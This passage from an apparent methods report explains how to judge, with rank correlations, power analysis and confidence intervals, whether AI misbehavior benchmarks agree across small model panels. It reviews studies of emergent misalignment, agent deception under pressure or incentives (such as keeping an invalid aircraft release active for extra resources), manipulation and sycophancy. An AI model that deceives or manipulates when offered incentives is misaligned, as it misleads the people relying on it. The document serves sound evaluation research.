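Many programs avoid shuffling by comparing m(n − 1)W with a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For two suites and eight models, this method requires a W of 1.005, but W cannot exceed 1, so even identical rankings would not be significant. In Legendre's simulations, the chi-square method was also too conservative compared with permutation when there were few suites, so permutation is the better choice here.

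### Epoch AI's benchmark correlations

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes a matrix of Spearman correlations between benchmarks. These benchmarks measure capability rather than misbehavior, but the statistical problems are the same. Epoch AI includes a benchmark only if it shares at least five models with each of the others. The median correlation is 0.73, which it takes as evidence for summarizing capability in a single index.

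For a pair of benchmarks that just meets the five-model minimum, a correlation of 0.73 is weak evidence. With five models, even a rho of 0.9 has a two-sided p-value of 0.08. The matrix also contains many pairs. Epoch AI reports 17 benchmarks in its summary and 15 in its account of the analysis, which would make 136 or 105 pairs. If all of them were unrelated, five to seven would on average pass a test with a 5% false positive rate. Someone who picks out one striking cell is therefore searching as the six-suite study did, but across many more pairs.

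The median is much harder to explain by chance, because unrelated benchmarks would have a median near zero. The comparison between categories is less certain. Epoch AI reports a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as math or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories, but its account of the analysis reverses these numbers.

Ruling out chance also doesn't explain why the benchmarks agree. Epoch AI warns that the range of release dates has a large effect on the correlations. Its data for the METR Time Horizons benchmark run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test of capability will rank models that far apart in the same order. Its Fiction.liveBench data cover only models released since December 2024, so that ranking has more room to differ from others. Mixing old and new models could have a similar effect on two misbehavior test suites if developers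 have generally improved on what both measure. The correlation would be real, but it might be weak evidence that the suites agree on this year's models.

Epoch AI also correlates each benchmark with its own Epoch Capabilities Index. The correlations range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Epoch AI says strong correlations are expected, because the index uses all of these benchmarks as inputs.

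### Why a ranking agrees with its own average

A suite that contributes to an average is partly being compared with itself. Suppose k suites are unrelated and their scores have the same variance, σ². The covariance between one suite and the average of all k is σ²/k, and the average has a standard deviation of σ/√k. The correlation between them is therefore

(σ²/k) / (σ × σ/√k) = 1/√k

The agreement expected by chance is 0.71 with two suites and 0.35 with eight. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for such a comparison, and the thresholds in the tables are wrong for it too.

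Comparing a suite with a combined ranking that includes it can inflate the agreement. In the eight-model example, adding each model's ranks on the two suites gives the combined order B, A, C, E, D, G, F, H. Each suite has a rho of 0.93 with this order but only 0.76 with the other suite. Comparing each suite with the average of the other suites avoids the problem. With only two suites, this is the same as the original comparison.

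Two averages that share most of their suites correlate even more strongly. If one average covers k unrelated suites and another leaves one of them out, their correlation is √((k − 1)/k), which is 0.96 for 13 suites.

### The emergent misalignment benchmark

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. The researchers trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured how much eight behaviors, including deception and sycophancy, increased afterward. For each dataset, they ranked the models by the average increase, which gave 13 rankings of the same eight models.

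The 13 rankings make 78 pairs with a mean rho of 0.80, which corresponds to a W of 0.82. This is strong evidence against chance, since a W of about 0.15 would be enough to reject chance for 13 rankings of eight models, although the eight models come from only four families. The lowest rho is 0.33, between a dataset of wrong math and one of bad medical advice. A rho of 0.33 would be unremarkable for two unrelated rankings, but it is also the lowest of 78 values, so it would be risky to conclude that these two datasets affect models in unusually different ways.

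Domingues and colleagues also removed one dataset at a time and compared the resulting overall ranking with the original. Rho was at least 0.905 every time, which shows that no single dataset determines the overall order. The mean of 0.80 is far more useful evidence that the datasets agree with each other, because two rankings that share 12 of 13 datasets would correlate highly even if the datasets were unrelated. If all 13 datasets were unrelated and had equal variance, the formula from Xu and colleagues gives an average rho of about 0.91 for eight models. The lowest of 13 such values would usually be somewhat below that, so 0.905 is a little better than unrelated datasets would produce.

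The same caution applies to the correlations between each behavior and the average of all behaviors. Pooled over the 104 combinations of model and dataset, these range from 0.59 for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to 0.92 for hallucination. Eight unrelated behaviors would still correlate with their own average at about 0.35, so there seems to be a common pattern, but it is weaker than the raw figures suggest. Within single datasets, with only eight models to rank, deception's correlation with the average ranges from −0.19 to 0.90, and some of that variation is probably noise.

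Other checks in the study compare different ways of scoring the same responses. Domingues and colleagues tried 15 combinations of scoring thresholds, and every resulting model ranking had a rho of at least 0.976 with the default ranking, the value produced by swapping two adjacent models. The two AI judges gave identical rankings. These results are reassuring about the scoring, but two scorings of the same responses should be related anyway, so rejecting the permutation null would add little evidence.

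A comparison with an older measure is a better test, because neither measure contains the other. The study that first described emergent misalignment used eight open-ended questions, and most later work has kept that approach. Domingues and colleagues put these questions to the same eight trained models and found a rho of 0.88 between the two rankings, well above the threshold of 0.738. However, the same two judges scored both measures, so any bias toward particular models could account for part of the agreement.

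Across all 104 combinations, the correlation between the two measures is 0.84. The combinations are not independent, because they come from just eight models and a model that resists one dataset often resists the others. Comparing 0.84 with the threshold for 104 independent items, about 0.19, would therefore overstate the evidence. A permutation test should keep each model's 13 results together and shuffle whole models, which brings the number of possible orders back to 40,320.

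## How many models it takes to show agreement or disagreement

A p-value from a finished comparison doesn't tell us whether the study had a reasonable chance of detecting agreement. Researchers can estimate that chance before they test any models, but they often don't. *Simplified Tools for Sample Size Determination for Correlation Coefficient Inference* (May, Ketchum and Looney) reports that none of 111 clinical research articles from 2014 justified the sample size of its correlation analysis.

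### Power from the Fisher transformation

Correlations are awkward to work with because they can't exceed 1, so estimates of a high correlation have more room to fall below the true value than above it. The Fisher transformation fixes most of this by stretching the ends of the scale:

z = ½ × ln((1 + rho) / (1 − rho))

A rho of 0.5 becomes 0.55 and a rho of 0.9 becomes 1.47. On the new scale, estimates follow a roughly normal curve around the true value. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed this variance for Spearman's rho with n models:

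variance of z = (1 + rho²/2) / (n − 3)

Suppose two suites have a true rho of 0.5 and a study compares them on ten models. The variance is 1.125/7, so the standard error is 0.40 and the true z of 0.55 is 1.37 standard errors above zero. A two-sided 5% test requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the study would detect the agreement only if chance raised its estimate by at least another 0.59 standard errors. That happens about 28% of the time.

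For a power of 80%, the true z must be 2.80 standard errors above zero. The first 1.96 reach the threshold, and the other 0.84 ensure that 80% of estimates land beyond it. Solving for n gives

n = 3 + (1 + rho²/2) × (2.80 / z)²

The second column of the table gives the share of model pairs that the two suites would rank in the same order if their scores followed a joint normal distribution.

| True rho | Pairs ordered alike | Models for 80% power | Power with 8 | Power with 10 | Power with 15 |
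|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 89 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 16 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 9 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

A panel of five to fifteen frontier models can detect very strong agreement but will usually miss moderate agreement. The true rho is the rank correlation the two suites would show across a large population of similar models. It includes the effect of noisy scores, so two short suites could measure the same thing and still have a true rho of only 0.7. Longer suites would raise that figure, but they would not change the number of models needed to detect a given rho.

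### How far to trust the approximation

Different versions of the calculation give similar answers. May and colleagues base the variance on the null value, which is zero here, and their formula gives 85, 30, 14 and 7 models for the four values of rho. The *Table of sample sizes required for tests* from MRC CBU, a Cambridge research unit, gives a simpler rule for the Pearson correlation, 8/r², which works out to 89, 32, 17 and 10. A difference of three models matters much more in a study of seven than in one of 30, so the last row of the table is the least precise in relative terms.

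The formula also has little direct support at these sizes. In Bonett and Wright's simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rho between 94.0% and 95.8% of the time, but the smallest sample was 20, so using the formula for eight or ten models is an extrapolation. With five models the formula fails, because only a perfect rho is significant and the Fisher transformation turns a rho of 1 into infinity.

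In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) tested Fisher intervals on real correlations between automatic metrics and human ratings of computer-written summaries. They randomly split the summarization systems and their inputs into halves, calculated a Fisher interval for the Pearson correlation in one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. It did 87% of the time with halves of eight systems, 85% with halves of about 12 and 72% with halves of 29.

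Deutsch and colleagues compare these figures with 95%, which seems too strict. The correlation in the other half is itself a noisy estimate, and even a perfect 95% interval for the true value would contain a second, equally noisy estimate only about 83% of the time. Compared with 83%, the interval's coverage was fine with eight and 12 systems and poor with 29. This is mildly reassuring for small panels, but it also shows that a larger sample doesn't guarantee a reliable interval.

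Scores with many ties or extreme values are a further problem. Ruscio (2008), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Spearman’s Rank Correlation with Ordinal Data*, confirmed that formula-based intervals perform worse on ordinal data, where ties are common, than on continuous data. According to *Testing the Significance of a Correlation With Nonnormal Data*, the permutation test often did better than the alternatives when samples had ten or fewer cases and were extremely non-normal. The Fisher formula is therefore a sensible choice for planning and rough intervals, and the permutation test for testing significance.

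### The interval for the eight-model example

The example's rho of 0.76 converts to a z of 1.00, with a standard error of 0.51. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back to rho gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.96. Eight models are therefore too few to tell whether the two suites are almost unrelated or nearly interchangeable. The R function *ci.spear*, described in R Documentation's *Confidence interval for a Spearman correlation*, does this calculation.

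For tau, Bonett and Wright use a variance of 0.437/(n − 4), which gives an interval of 0.002 to 0.86. The suites could therefore order anywhere from 50% to 93% of model pairs alike. The interval just excludes zero, although the permutation test gave tau a p-value of 0.06. Bonett and Wright cite a study that found the tau interval works reasonably well with more than ten cases. With eight models, the permutation test is the better guide to significance.

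This width is normal for a small sample. May and colleagues give an example with six cases and a Pearson correlation of 0.9. The p-value is 0.015, which looks convincing, but the interval runs from 0.33 to 0.99. They argue that researchers should usually choose a sample large enough to give a usefully narrow interval, rather than one just large enough to detect a correlation above zero.

Estimating rho precisely takes many models. Bonett and Wright calculate that if the estimated rho is 0.7, it takes 60 models to get a confidence interval 0.3 wide, from 0.52 to 0.82. If the estimate is 0.5, an interval of the same width takes 111. Few comparisons of frontier models could include close to 60 models, so most will have to report a wide interval.

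### Why significant results overstate agreement

With eight models, rho has to reach 0.738 to be significant. If the true rho is 0.5, only about one study in five will find a significant result, and each of those will overstate the agreement by at least 0.24. The average significant rho would be about 0.82 on the Fisher approximation. With 30 models and the same true rho, most studies would find a significant result, and the average significant rho would be about 0.54.

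The overstatement comes from selection, because small samples don't inflate correlations on their own. Zimmerman, Zumbo and Williams found in simulations that sample correlations average slightly less than the true value, and that the gap is somewhat larger for Spearman's rho. If the true rho is 0.5, studies of eight models would average about 0.45 when all of them are counted. Reported correlations become too high when journals publish only the significant ones, or when an analyst with many pairs of suites writes about the strongest.

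If eight models give a significant rho of 0.8, a new panel will therefore probably give a lower one. A second study that finds no significant agreement wouldn't contradict the first. If the true rho is 0.5, each study has about a 20% chance of finding significant agreement, and the chance that both find it is about 4%.

### What counts as evidence of disagreement

A non-significant coefficient doesn't show that two suites disagree. To claim disagreement, a researcher needs to say how much agreement would matter and then show that the coefficient's whole confidence interval lies below that level.

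Suppose a regulator would accept one suite in place of another only if their true rho was at least 0.7. The next table gives the highest observed rho whose 95% interval falls entirely below 0.7. The last column gives the chance of observing a rho that low or lower if the suites are unrelated.

| Models | Highest rho that rules out 0.7 | Chance if the suites are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.01 | 49% |
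| 10 | 0.12 | 63% |
| 12 | 0.20 | 73% |
| 15 | 0.28 | 84% |

With eight models, an observed rho of zero has a confidence interval of −0.70 to 0.70, so even that result would not quite rule out strong agreement. A study of eight models that reports a rho of 0.3 has little basis for concluding that the suites "do not agree", because its interval extends above 0.8.

Showing that agreement is only somewhat too low takes far more models. May and colleagues estimate the sample size needed to show that a true rho of 0.5 is below 0.7, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% threshold. They read about 70 from their chart, and their formula gives about 80. A small panel can therefore sometimes show that two suites are far from interchangeable, but not that their agreement is slightly too low.

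### When two models really change places

Showing that two suites rank a particular pair of models in opposite orders can be much easier than showing that their overall rankings disagree. Suppose model X behaves better than model Y on one suite and worse on another. The data establish a reversal only if the interval for each difference excludes zero. Adding scenarios to both suites narrows these intervals without requiring more models.

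None of the six reversed pairs in the eight-model example passes. The most lopsided pair is F and G. F had three fewer flags than G on suite 1 and five more on suite 2. With 100 scenarios per suite, the margins of error are about eight and seven percentage points respectively, so either difference could be noise.

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a claim of this kind with much more data. Its benchmark of deception by AI agents contains 1,532 pairs of tasks, each with a neutral version and an induced version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between goals. In one task, an agent learns that the authorization behind an aircraft release is no longer valid. The induced version offers the agent extra processing resources if it keeps the release active. The paper reports that models that rarely deceive in the neutral versions can become much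 more deceptive in the induced ones, "even reversing their rankings".

The clearest cases are in the long-horizon tasks, where agents must track changing facts over several steps. There are 550 pairs of these.

| Model | Deception, neutral | Deception, induced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.5% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 21.7% | 99.5% |
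| GLM 5.3-Flash | 33.1% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 50.5% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.1% | 78.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.7% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.3% | 83.3% |

Grok 4.5 deceived 50 percentage points less often than Claude Sonnet 5 in the neutral tasks and 21 points more often in the induced ones. If all 550 tasks were independent, the margins of error would be about 4.4 and 3.5 points. But they aren't independent, because the researchers wrote 55 basic tasks and expanded each into ten variants. In the worst case, all ten variants of a task would produce the same behavior, and the real sample would be only 55. The margins would then be about 14 and 11 points, still well below the differences. So this reversal is real, at least for these kinds of tasks, and it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for every pair of models in all three task families.

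Many of the other reversals are less certain. The neutral and induced orders disagree on 20 of the 36 pairs of models in the table. About 14 of these reversals pass the test if the tasks are independent, but only five pass in the worst case. The reversal between DeepSeek V4-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 fails either way. Their induced rates are 20 points apart, but their neutral rates differ by less than three, so perhaps only the size of the gap changed, not its direction. The paper also reports that Grok 4.5 rose to the highest induced rate, but its lead over DeepSeek V4-Pro is one task out of 550.

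The paper reports another reversal between types of task. Under inducement, DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived more often than Claude Sonnet 5 in tool-use tasks (80.6% against 36.2%) but less often in coding tasks (21.9% against 68.1%). These gaps of 44 and 46 points also exceed the margin of error. The coding tasks come from 16 software repositories, and even if each repository counted as one independent task, the margin would be about 31 points.

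The reversals are a little harder to interpret because a refusal doesn't count as deception, so a model can lower its deception rate by refusing more often. In a separate experiment on tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 5 refused 24.2% of the time with one inducement and 57.0% with four, while its deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%. Part of the Claude models' advantage over Grok 4.5 under inducement may therefore come from refusals. The judge, Claude Fable 5, was also a Claude model, although it agreed with human reviewers on 97 of 100 cases.

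Rho between the neutral and induced orders is −0.10 for long-horizon tasks, 0.48 for tool use and 0.63 for coding. A complete reversal would give −1, so it would also be wrong to conclude that inducements reverse the whole ranking. With nine models, the intervals are −0.72 to 0.61, −0.31 to 0.88 and −0.13 to 0.93, and only the long-horizon interval excludes a true rho of 0.7. Four of the induced long-horizon rates are above 97%, so their order is partly noise, which may have lowered the coefficient.

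DecepEval therefore provides strong evidence that some of these models change rank between the neutral and induced rankings. Because it covers only nine models, it provides weak evidence about how well neutral rankings predict induced rankings for models in general.

### A persuasion study with fifteen models

Unlike most comparisons, *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) explains how many models it uses and why. It adapts nine published tests of persuasiveness to a common setup and runs them on the same 15 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, the model makes an honest case for an opinion, while others call for manipulation, such as playing a con artist who tries to get money from another AI model.

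They chose 15 models partly to follow earlier advice to use at least ten, and partly because a rank correlation across 15 models has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. They considered this enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none. That is about right for a single pair of tests. The power is 0.77 when the true rho is 0.7, but only about 0.14 when it is 0.25.

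The average rho across the eight tests with reliable scores was 0.25, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.50 that allows for the choice of models. Including the ninth test, which gave unstable results, hardly changed the average. Correcting for noise in the scores raised the average only to 0.29.

Dementaviciute and colleagues had named 0.7 in advance as a common reference level for tests of the same thing. The upper limit for the average rho is 0.50, well below that level, which is much better evidence that the tests disagree than a list of non-significant coefficients. This conclusion was possible because the average draws on 28 pairs of tests, which makes it more precise than any single coefficient. But it applies only to the average, and some tests could still agree strongly. The highest rho for any pair was 0.73, with a Fisher interval of about 0.28 to 0.92.

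The study is less informative about where the disagreement comes from. It suggests that agreement is weaker among frontier models, which regulators care most about, but five models are too few to establish this. The average rho was 0.35 among the ten smaller models that the researchers ran themselves and 0.00 (interval −0.16 to 0.19) among the five frontier models. The interval comes from resampling the test items and doesn't account for the choice of models, so five other frontier models might well have given a different average. The five are probably also closer together in ability than the smaller models, which makes them harder to rank consistently.

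The number of tests was another limit. The researchers grouped the eight reliable tests in 18 ways to see which kinds agreed with each other. The five tests of honest persuasion had an average rho of 0.56 with each other, while the three manipulation tests had almost no agreement with each other (0.03) or with the honest persuasion tests (0.06). Overall, pairs of tests of the same kind averaged 0.45, compared with 0.06 for mixed pairs. The p-value for this difference was 0.036 before correction for the 18 groupings and 0.39 after.

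This comparison could hardly have given a clear result, because there are only 56 ways to divide eight tests into groups of five and three, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/56, or 0.018. Another comparison split the tests into two groups of four, according to whether they used relative or absolute scores. Its p-value was 0.029, the lowest possible for such a split, but rose to 0.32 after correction. Adding models would not have changed these limits, because the groups were made up of tests, not models.

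A smaller effect was easier to establish. The main analysis gave refusals a score of zero, and leaving them out raised the average rho from 0.25 to 0.34. The interval for this increase is 0.06 to 0.14, which is narrow because both averages use the same models and the same resampled items. But 0.054 of the 0.090 increase came from one model, Claude Fable 5.1, which refused every round of one game. The increase is well established for this panel, but it might be much smaller in a panel without that model.

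Dementaviciute and colleagues also describe a study in which Zaman and colleagues ranked six models in each of six manipulation environments. The average rho across the 15 pairs of environments was 0.055, and Zaman and colleagues concluded that models have no stable propensity to manipulate. With six models, a single rho of 0.055 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.79 to 0.83. Averaging narrows this interval, but all 15 pairs use the same six models. The conclusion may be right, but six models are too few to support one that strong.

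### Whether one pair of suites agrees better than another

With ten models, a rho of 0.8 for one pair of suites and 0.5 for another rarely justifies saying that the first pair agrees better. Both coefficients are estimated with error, and the error in their difference is larger than the error in either.

Suppose the two pairs involve four different suites with independent errors. With ten models, the standard errors of z are 0.43 and 0.40, which combine to 0.59. The two values of z are 0.55 apart, which is less than one standard error. If 0.8 and 0.5 were the true values, a study with ten models would detect the difference about 15% of the time, and a study would need about 67 models for 80% power. With ten models, if one pair had an observed rho of 0.5, the other would need a rho of about 0.94 to be significantly higher.

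Comparisons often share a suite, for example when a researcher asks which of two cheap suites better matches an expensive one. The errors then tend to move together and partly cancel, which raises power. Power can still be very low, as Deutsch and colleagues found in a simulation based on 16 summarization systems. They tested whether a standard metric agreed better with human ratings than a deliberately worse version that used only a random share of each summary's words. When comparing the systems' average scores, two common methods, Williams' test and a paired bootstrap, had almost zero power whatever share of the words was used. A permutation test that swapped the two metrics' scores on individual summaries had more power.

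High correlations are easier to tell apart. Deutsch and colleagues also looked at 231 comparisons between machine translation metrics whose correlations with human ratings averaged 0.9. Using Williams' test, they found 81 significant differences, but only three remained when they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6.

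## Choosing the models when versions change and families overlap

The power calculations assume that a panel is a random sample of unrelated models, which real panels rarely are. Several models usually come from the same company, most are of similar quality, and some change or disappear before the second suite runs. These factors affect the coefficient even when the suites stay the same.

### Wide and narrow panels

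In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) studied how the choice of models affects agreement between benchmarks. They took over 40 benchmarks, mostly of capability, with results up to January 2024, and calculated tau on many different subsets of models. With small subsets, tau had a standard deviation of nearly 0.25, so two studies of the same pair of benchmarks could easily report taus of 0.4 and 0.8 just because they tested different models.

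The choice of models also mattered. Subsets of neighbors in the ranking gave a lower tau than random subsets of the same size, and the gap was wider for small subsets. The eight-model example shows the same pattern. The average tau across all 56 possible sets of five models is exactly the full panel's 0.57, because every pair of models appears in equally many sets. The four sets of neighbors on suite 1 (A–E, B–F, C–G and D–H) average only 0.45. They leave out distant pairs such as A and H, which both suites rank in the same order.

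Statisticians call this restriction of range. Suppose each suite's score is the sum of a quality that both suites measure, with variance V across the panel, and something specific to that suite, with variance U. The correlation between the two suites is then

V / (V + U)

If V is 4 and U is 1, the correlation is 0.8. Halving the panel's spread in the shared quality reduces V to 1 and the correlation to 0.5, and halving the spread again reduces the correlation to 0.2, even though the suites are equally good in all three cases.

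Neighbors are also hard to tell apart on a single benchmark. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) found that 391 of 394 claims that one model beats the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard lacked statistical support. Perlitz and colleagues took the published scores as given, so their results don't show how much of the low agreement among neighbors is noise.

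They advise using at least ten models, sampled at random from the whole range of sizes, architectures and training methods. Together with their other recommendations, such as averaging several reference benchmarks, this cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. However, a wide panel mainly shows whether two suites can tell good models from bad ones, and a company choosing among five frontier models needs to know whether the suites can order nearly equal models. Two suites can have a stable correlation of 0.8 on a wide panel but only 0.2 among the five finalists, so adding weaker models to the panel would not help that company.

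Perlitz and colleagues also recommend reporting agreement separately for sets of 5, 10 and 20 models with neighboring ranks, which partly solves this problem. But a panel of eight has only four such sets of five, and each gives a very uncertain tau. It is probably better to choose the panel to fit the decision and to publish the range of scores next to the coefficient.

They also propose judging a benchmark against its peers, counting it as agreeing with a reference if its correlation with that reference is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks. This is useful for picking the better of two suites. However, if the correlations were normally distributed, about 84% of benchmarks would pass even if they all agreed poorly with the reference.

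Suites that measure misbehavior need models that differ in their propensity to misbehave, and frontier models can differ a lot in propensity even when their abilities are similar. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the flagship models of most major developers did about equally well on abstract reasoning, but their scores for resisting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) ran from 0.25 for Grok-4 to a perfect 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.1. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 economic games. Their coordination scores all fell between 0.62 and 0.85, but their rates of cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma ran from 1.5% to 71.5%. A panel of only frontier models may therefore have a wide enough range of propensity, depending on the behavior.

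### Why models from one developer are not independent

A developer tends to train its models on similar data with similar safety methods, so they often behave alike. In Affonso's games, four frontier Claude models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. The developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. If a developer's training happens to help on both suites, all of its models will rank well on both, and an ordinary test will count that one coincidence several times.

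Suppose a panel has 12 models, three from each of four developers. In the extreme case, each developer's models take three consecutive places on both suites, always in the same order. The two rankings can then differ only in how they order the developers, which leaves 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible arrangements instead of 479,001,600. Even if the rankings match perfectly, the one-sided p-value is 1/24, or 4.2%, and the two-sided p-value is 8.3%.

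Anything less than perfect agreement is weak evidence. If two neighboring developers trade places in suite 2, the correct one-sided p-value is 0.17, because four of the 24 possible developer orderings agree at least that well. A standard test for 12 models would give a p-value below 0.001, since rho is still 0.81 and tau 0.73.

Most panels lie somewhere between this case and full independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to express such overlap as an effective number. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

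k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli asked nine AI models from seven families to label pairs of sentences and compared their answers with a majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth only about 2.2 independent judges.

A rank correlation between two suites needs a slightly different version. Related models inflate the evidence only if they resemble each other on both suites. If the resemblance exists only on suite 1, shuffling suite 2's ranking is still a fair test. With N models, m from each developer, the effective number is roughly

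N / (1 + (m − 1) × r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between models from the same developer on each suite. For 12 models in groups of three, correlations of 0.5 on both suites leave the equivalent of eight independent models, and correlations of 0.8 leave about five.

It is hard to know what values to use. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models on a leaderboard of 349 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. Sharing a developer was associated with an extra 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture with another 7.6. On a second leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with only 2.2 extra points. Accurate models also made similar mistakes even when they came from different developers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*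 (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities and found strongly correlated errors across all of them, but models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than the rest.

These studies measure mistakes on questions rather than propensities, so their figures can't simply be used for r₁ and r₂. Such figures can also depend heavily on the method. For one family of models, Yang and Chen found that the correlation between overall scores was 0.46 when they resampled individual questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects.

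The developer's name is also an imperfect guide. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

With so few models, it is usually more practical to keep each developer's models together when shuffling, or to repeat the analysis with one model per developer. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) similarly reduced 148 models to 96 families by keeping the highest-scoring model from each. Its estimate of how many separate dimensions the benchmarks measure fell only from 4.80 to 4.33. For a comparison of misbehavior, a rule that ignores the scores, such as taking each developer's newest flagship, is safer than choosing the best-behaved model. However, using one model per developer would shrink a panel of 12 models from four developers to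 four models, which is too few for a two-sided 5% test.

### Agreement that comes from general capability

Two suites can also agree because both track a third variable, and general capability is the most obvious candidate. If the suites correlate with capability at a and b and have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be a × b.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow capability. It combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and calculated that score's rho with each safety benchmark across 26 chat models. Rho was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognizes moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. Rho was negative for tests of propensity, at −0.50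 for MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games with opportunities for unethical behavior, and −0.67 for sycophancy, where more capable models did worse.

When comparing suites, a strong negative correlation with capability is as much of a problem as a strong positive one. Ren and colleagues treated negative correlations as reassuring because they were worried that developers would present capability gains as safety gains. But two suites that each correlate at −0.67 with capability will correlate at about 0.45 with each other, even if they share nothing else. Pairing one of them with a suite like ETHICS would give about −0.55, which could look like a real conflict between two kinds of good behavior.

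Their models are now old and mostly small, and later studies have had mixed results. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie under pressure, reports a rho of −0.60 between training compute and honesty across 27 models, compared with 0.87 between training compute and factual accuracy. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak correlation between its overall risky-behavior score and LMArena Elo, a rating based on users' votes. But *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which scored 24 models on 37 behaviors, found that 95% of the correlations between behaviors were positive. The general factor behind them correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across 19 models, so capability could account for about half of its variance.

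The persuasion study by Dementaviciute and colleagues tested how much of the agreement between its tests could be explained by model capability. The tests' correlations with capability ranged from −0.57 to 0.90, with the negative value coming from a test that more capable models more often declined to do. When the researchers removed the effect of capability from the eight reliable rankings, the average rho between them fell from 0.25 to 0.15, and 21 of the 28 pairs changed significantly. Agreement between particular tests therefore changed much more than the average did.

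Apart from any shared dependence on capability, two suites could agree because both reward a model that refuses almost everything. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks and needed three factors to describe the differences between 134 models. One factor was how readily a model refuses. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 with each other. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.

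A company that wants to know if two suites recommend the same model can use their agreement whatever its cause, but a researcher who claims that both suites measure deception needs to rule out capability as the cause. Agreement that comes only from capability will also tend to disappear among equally capable models.

### Why partial correlation helps so little

The standard way to remove a shared cause is a partial correlation. If r is the correlation between the suites, and a and b are their correlations with capability, it is

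(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose two suites rank ten models with a rho of 0.7 between them, and each suite has a rho of 0.6 with capability. The partial correlation is (0.7 − 0.36)/0.64 = 0.53. Controlling for one variable reduces precision about as much as losing one model, so the approximate 95% interval is −0.26 to 0.90. This interval is consistent with capability explaining all of the agreement or almost none of it.

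The adjustment also depends on a and b, the two correlations with capability, which are estimated from the same ten models. With that few models, the interval for a rho of 0.6 runs from about −0.11 to 0.91. The partial correlation would be 0.67 if both true correlations with capability were 0.3, but 0.17 if both were 0.8.

Analysts also have to choose a measure of capability. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with other measures across 20 models and found correlations from 0.75 for LMArena Elo to 0.97 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Of the 15 correlations with capability that the study reported, 14 kept the same sign under every measure, which supports their direction but not their size. Results can also depend on how analysts adjust for capability. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across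 Language Models* (2026) looked for predictors of shared failures between models, and its main estimate was −0.026 with a linear control for capability and −0.143 with a rank-based control.

With ten models, reporting all three correlation coefficients (suite 1 with suite 2, and each suite with capability) is more informative than reporting the partial correlation alone. If both suites correlate more strongly with capability than with each other, it would be unwise to claim that they share anything more specific than capability.

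### Versions, dates and settings

A comparison of two suites requires that both tested the same models, but a shared model name doesn't guarantee this. Most frontier models run on a company's servers and are available only through an API, an interface that lets outside software send them requests. The company can update a model without changing its name. Even without an update, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note, behavior can change when requests go to a different hosting provider, or when the host stores the model at lower numerical precision or changes the software that runs it.

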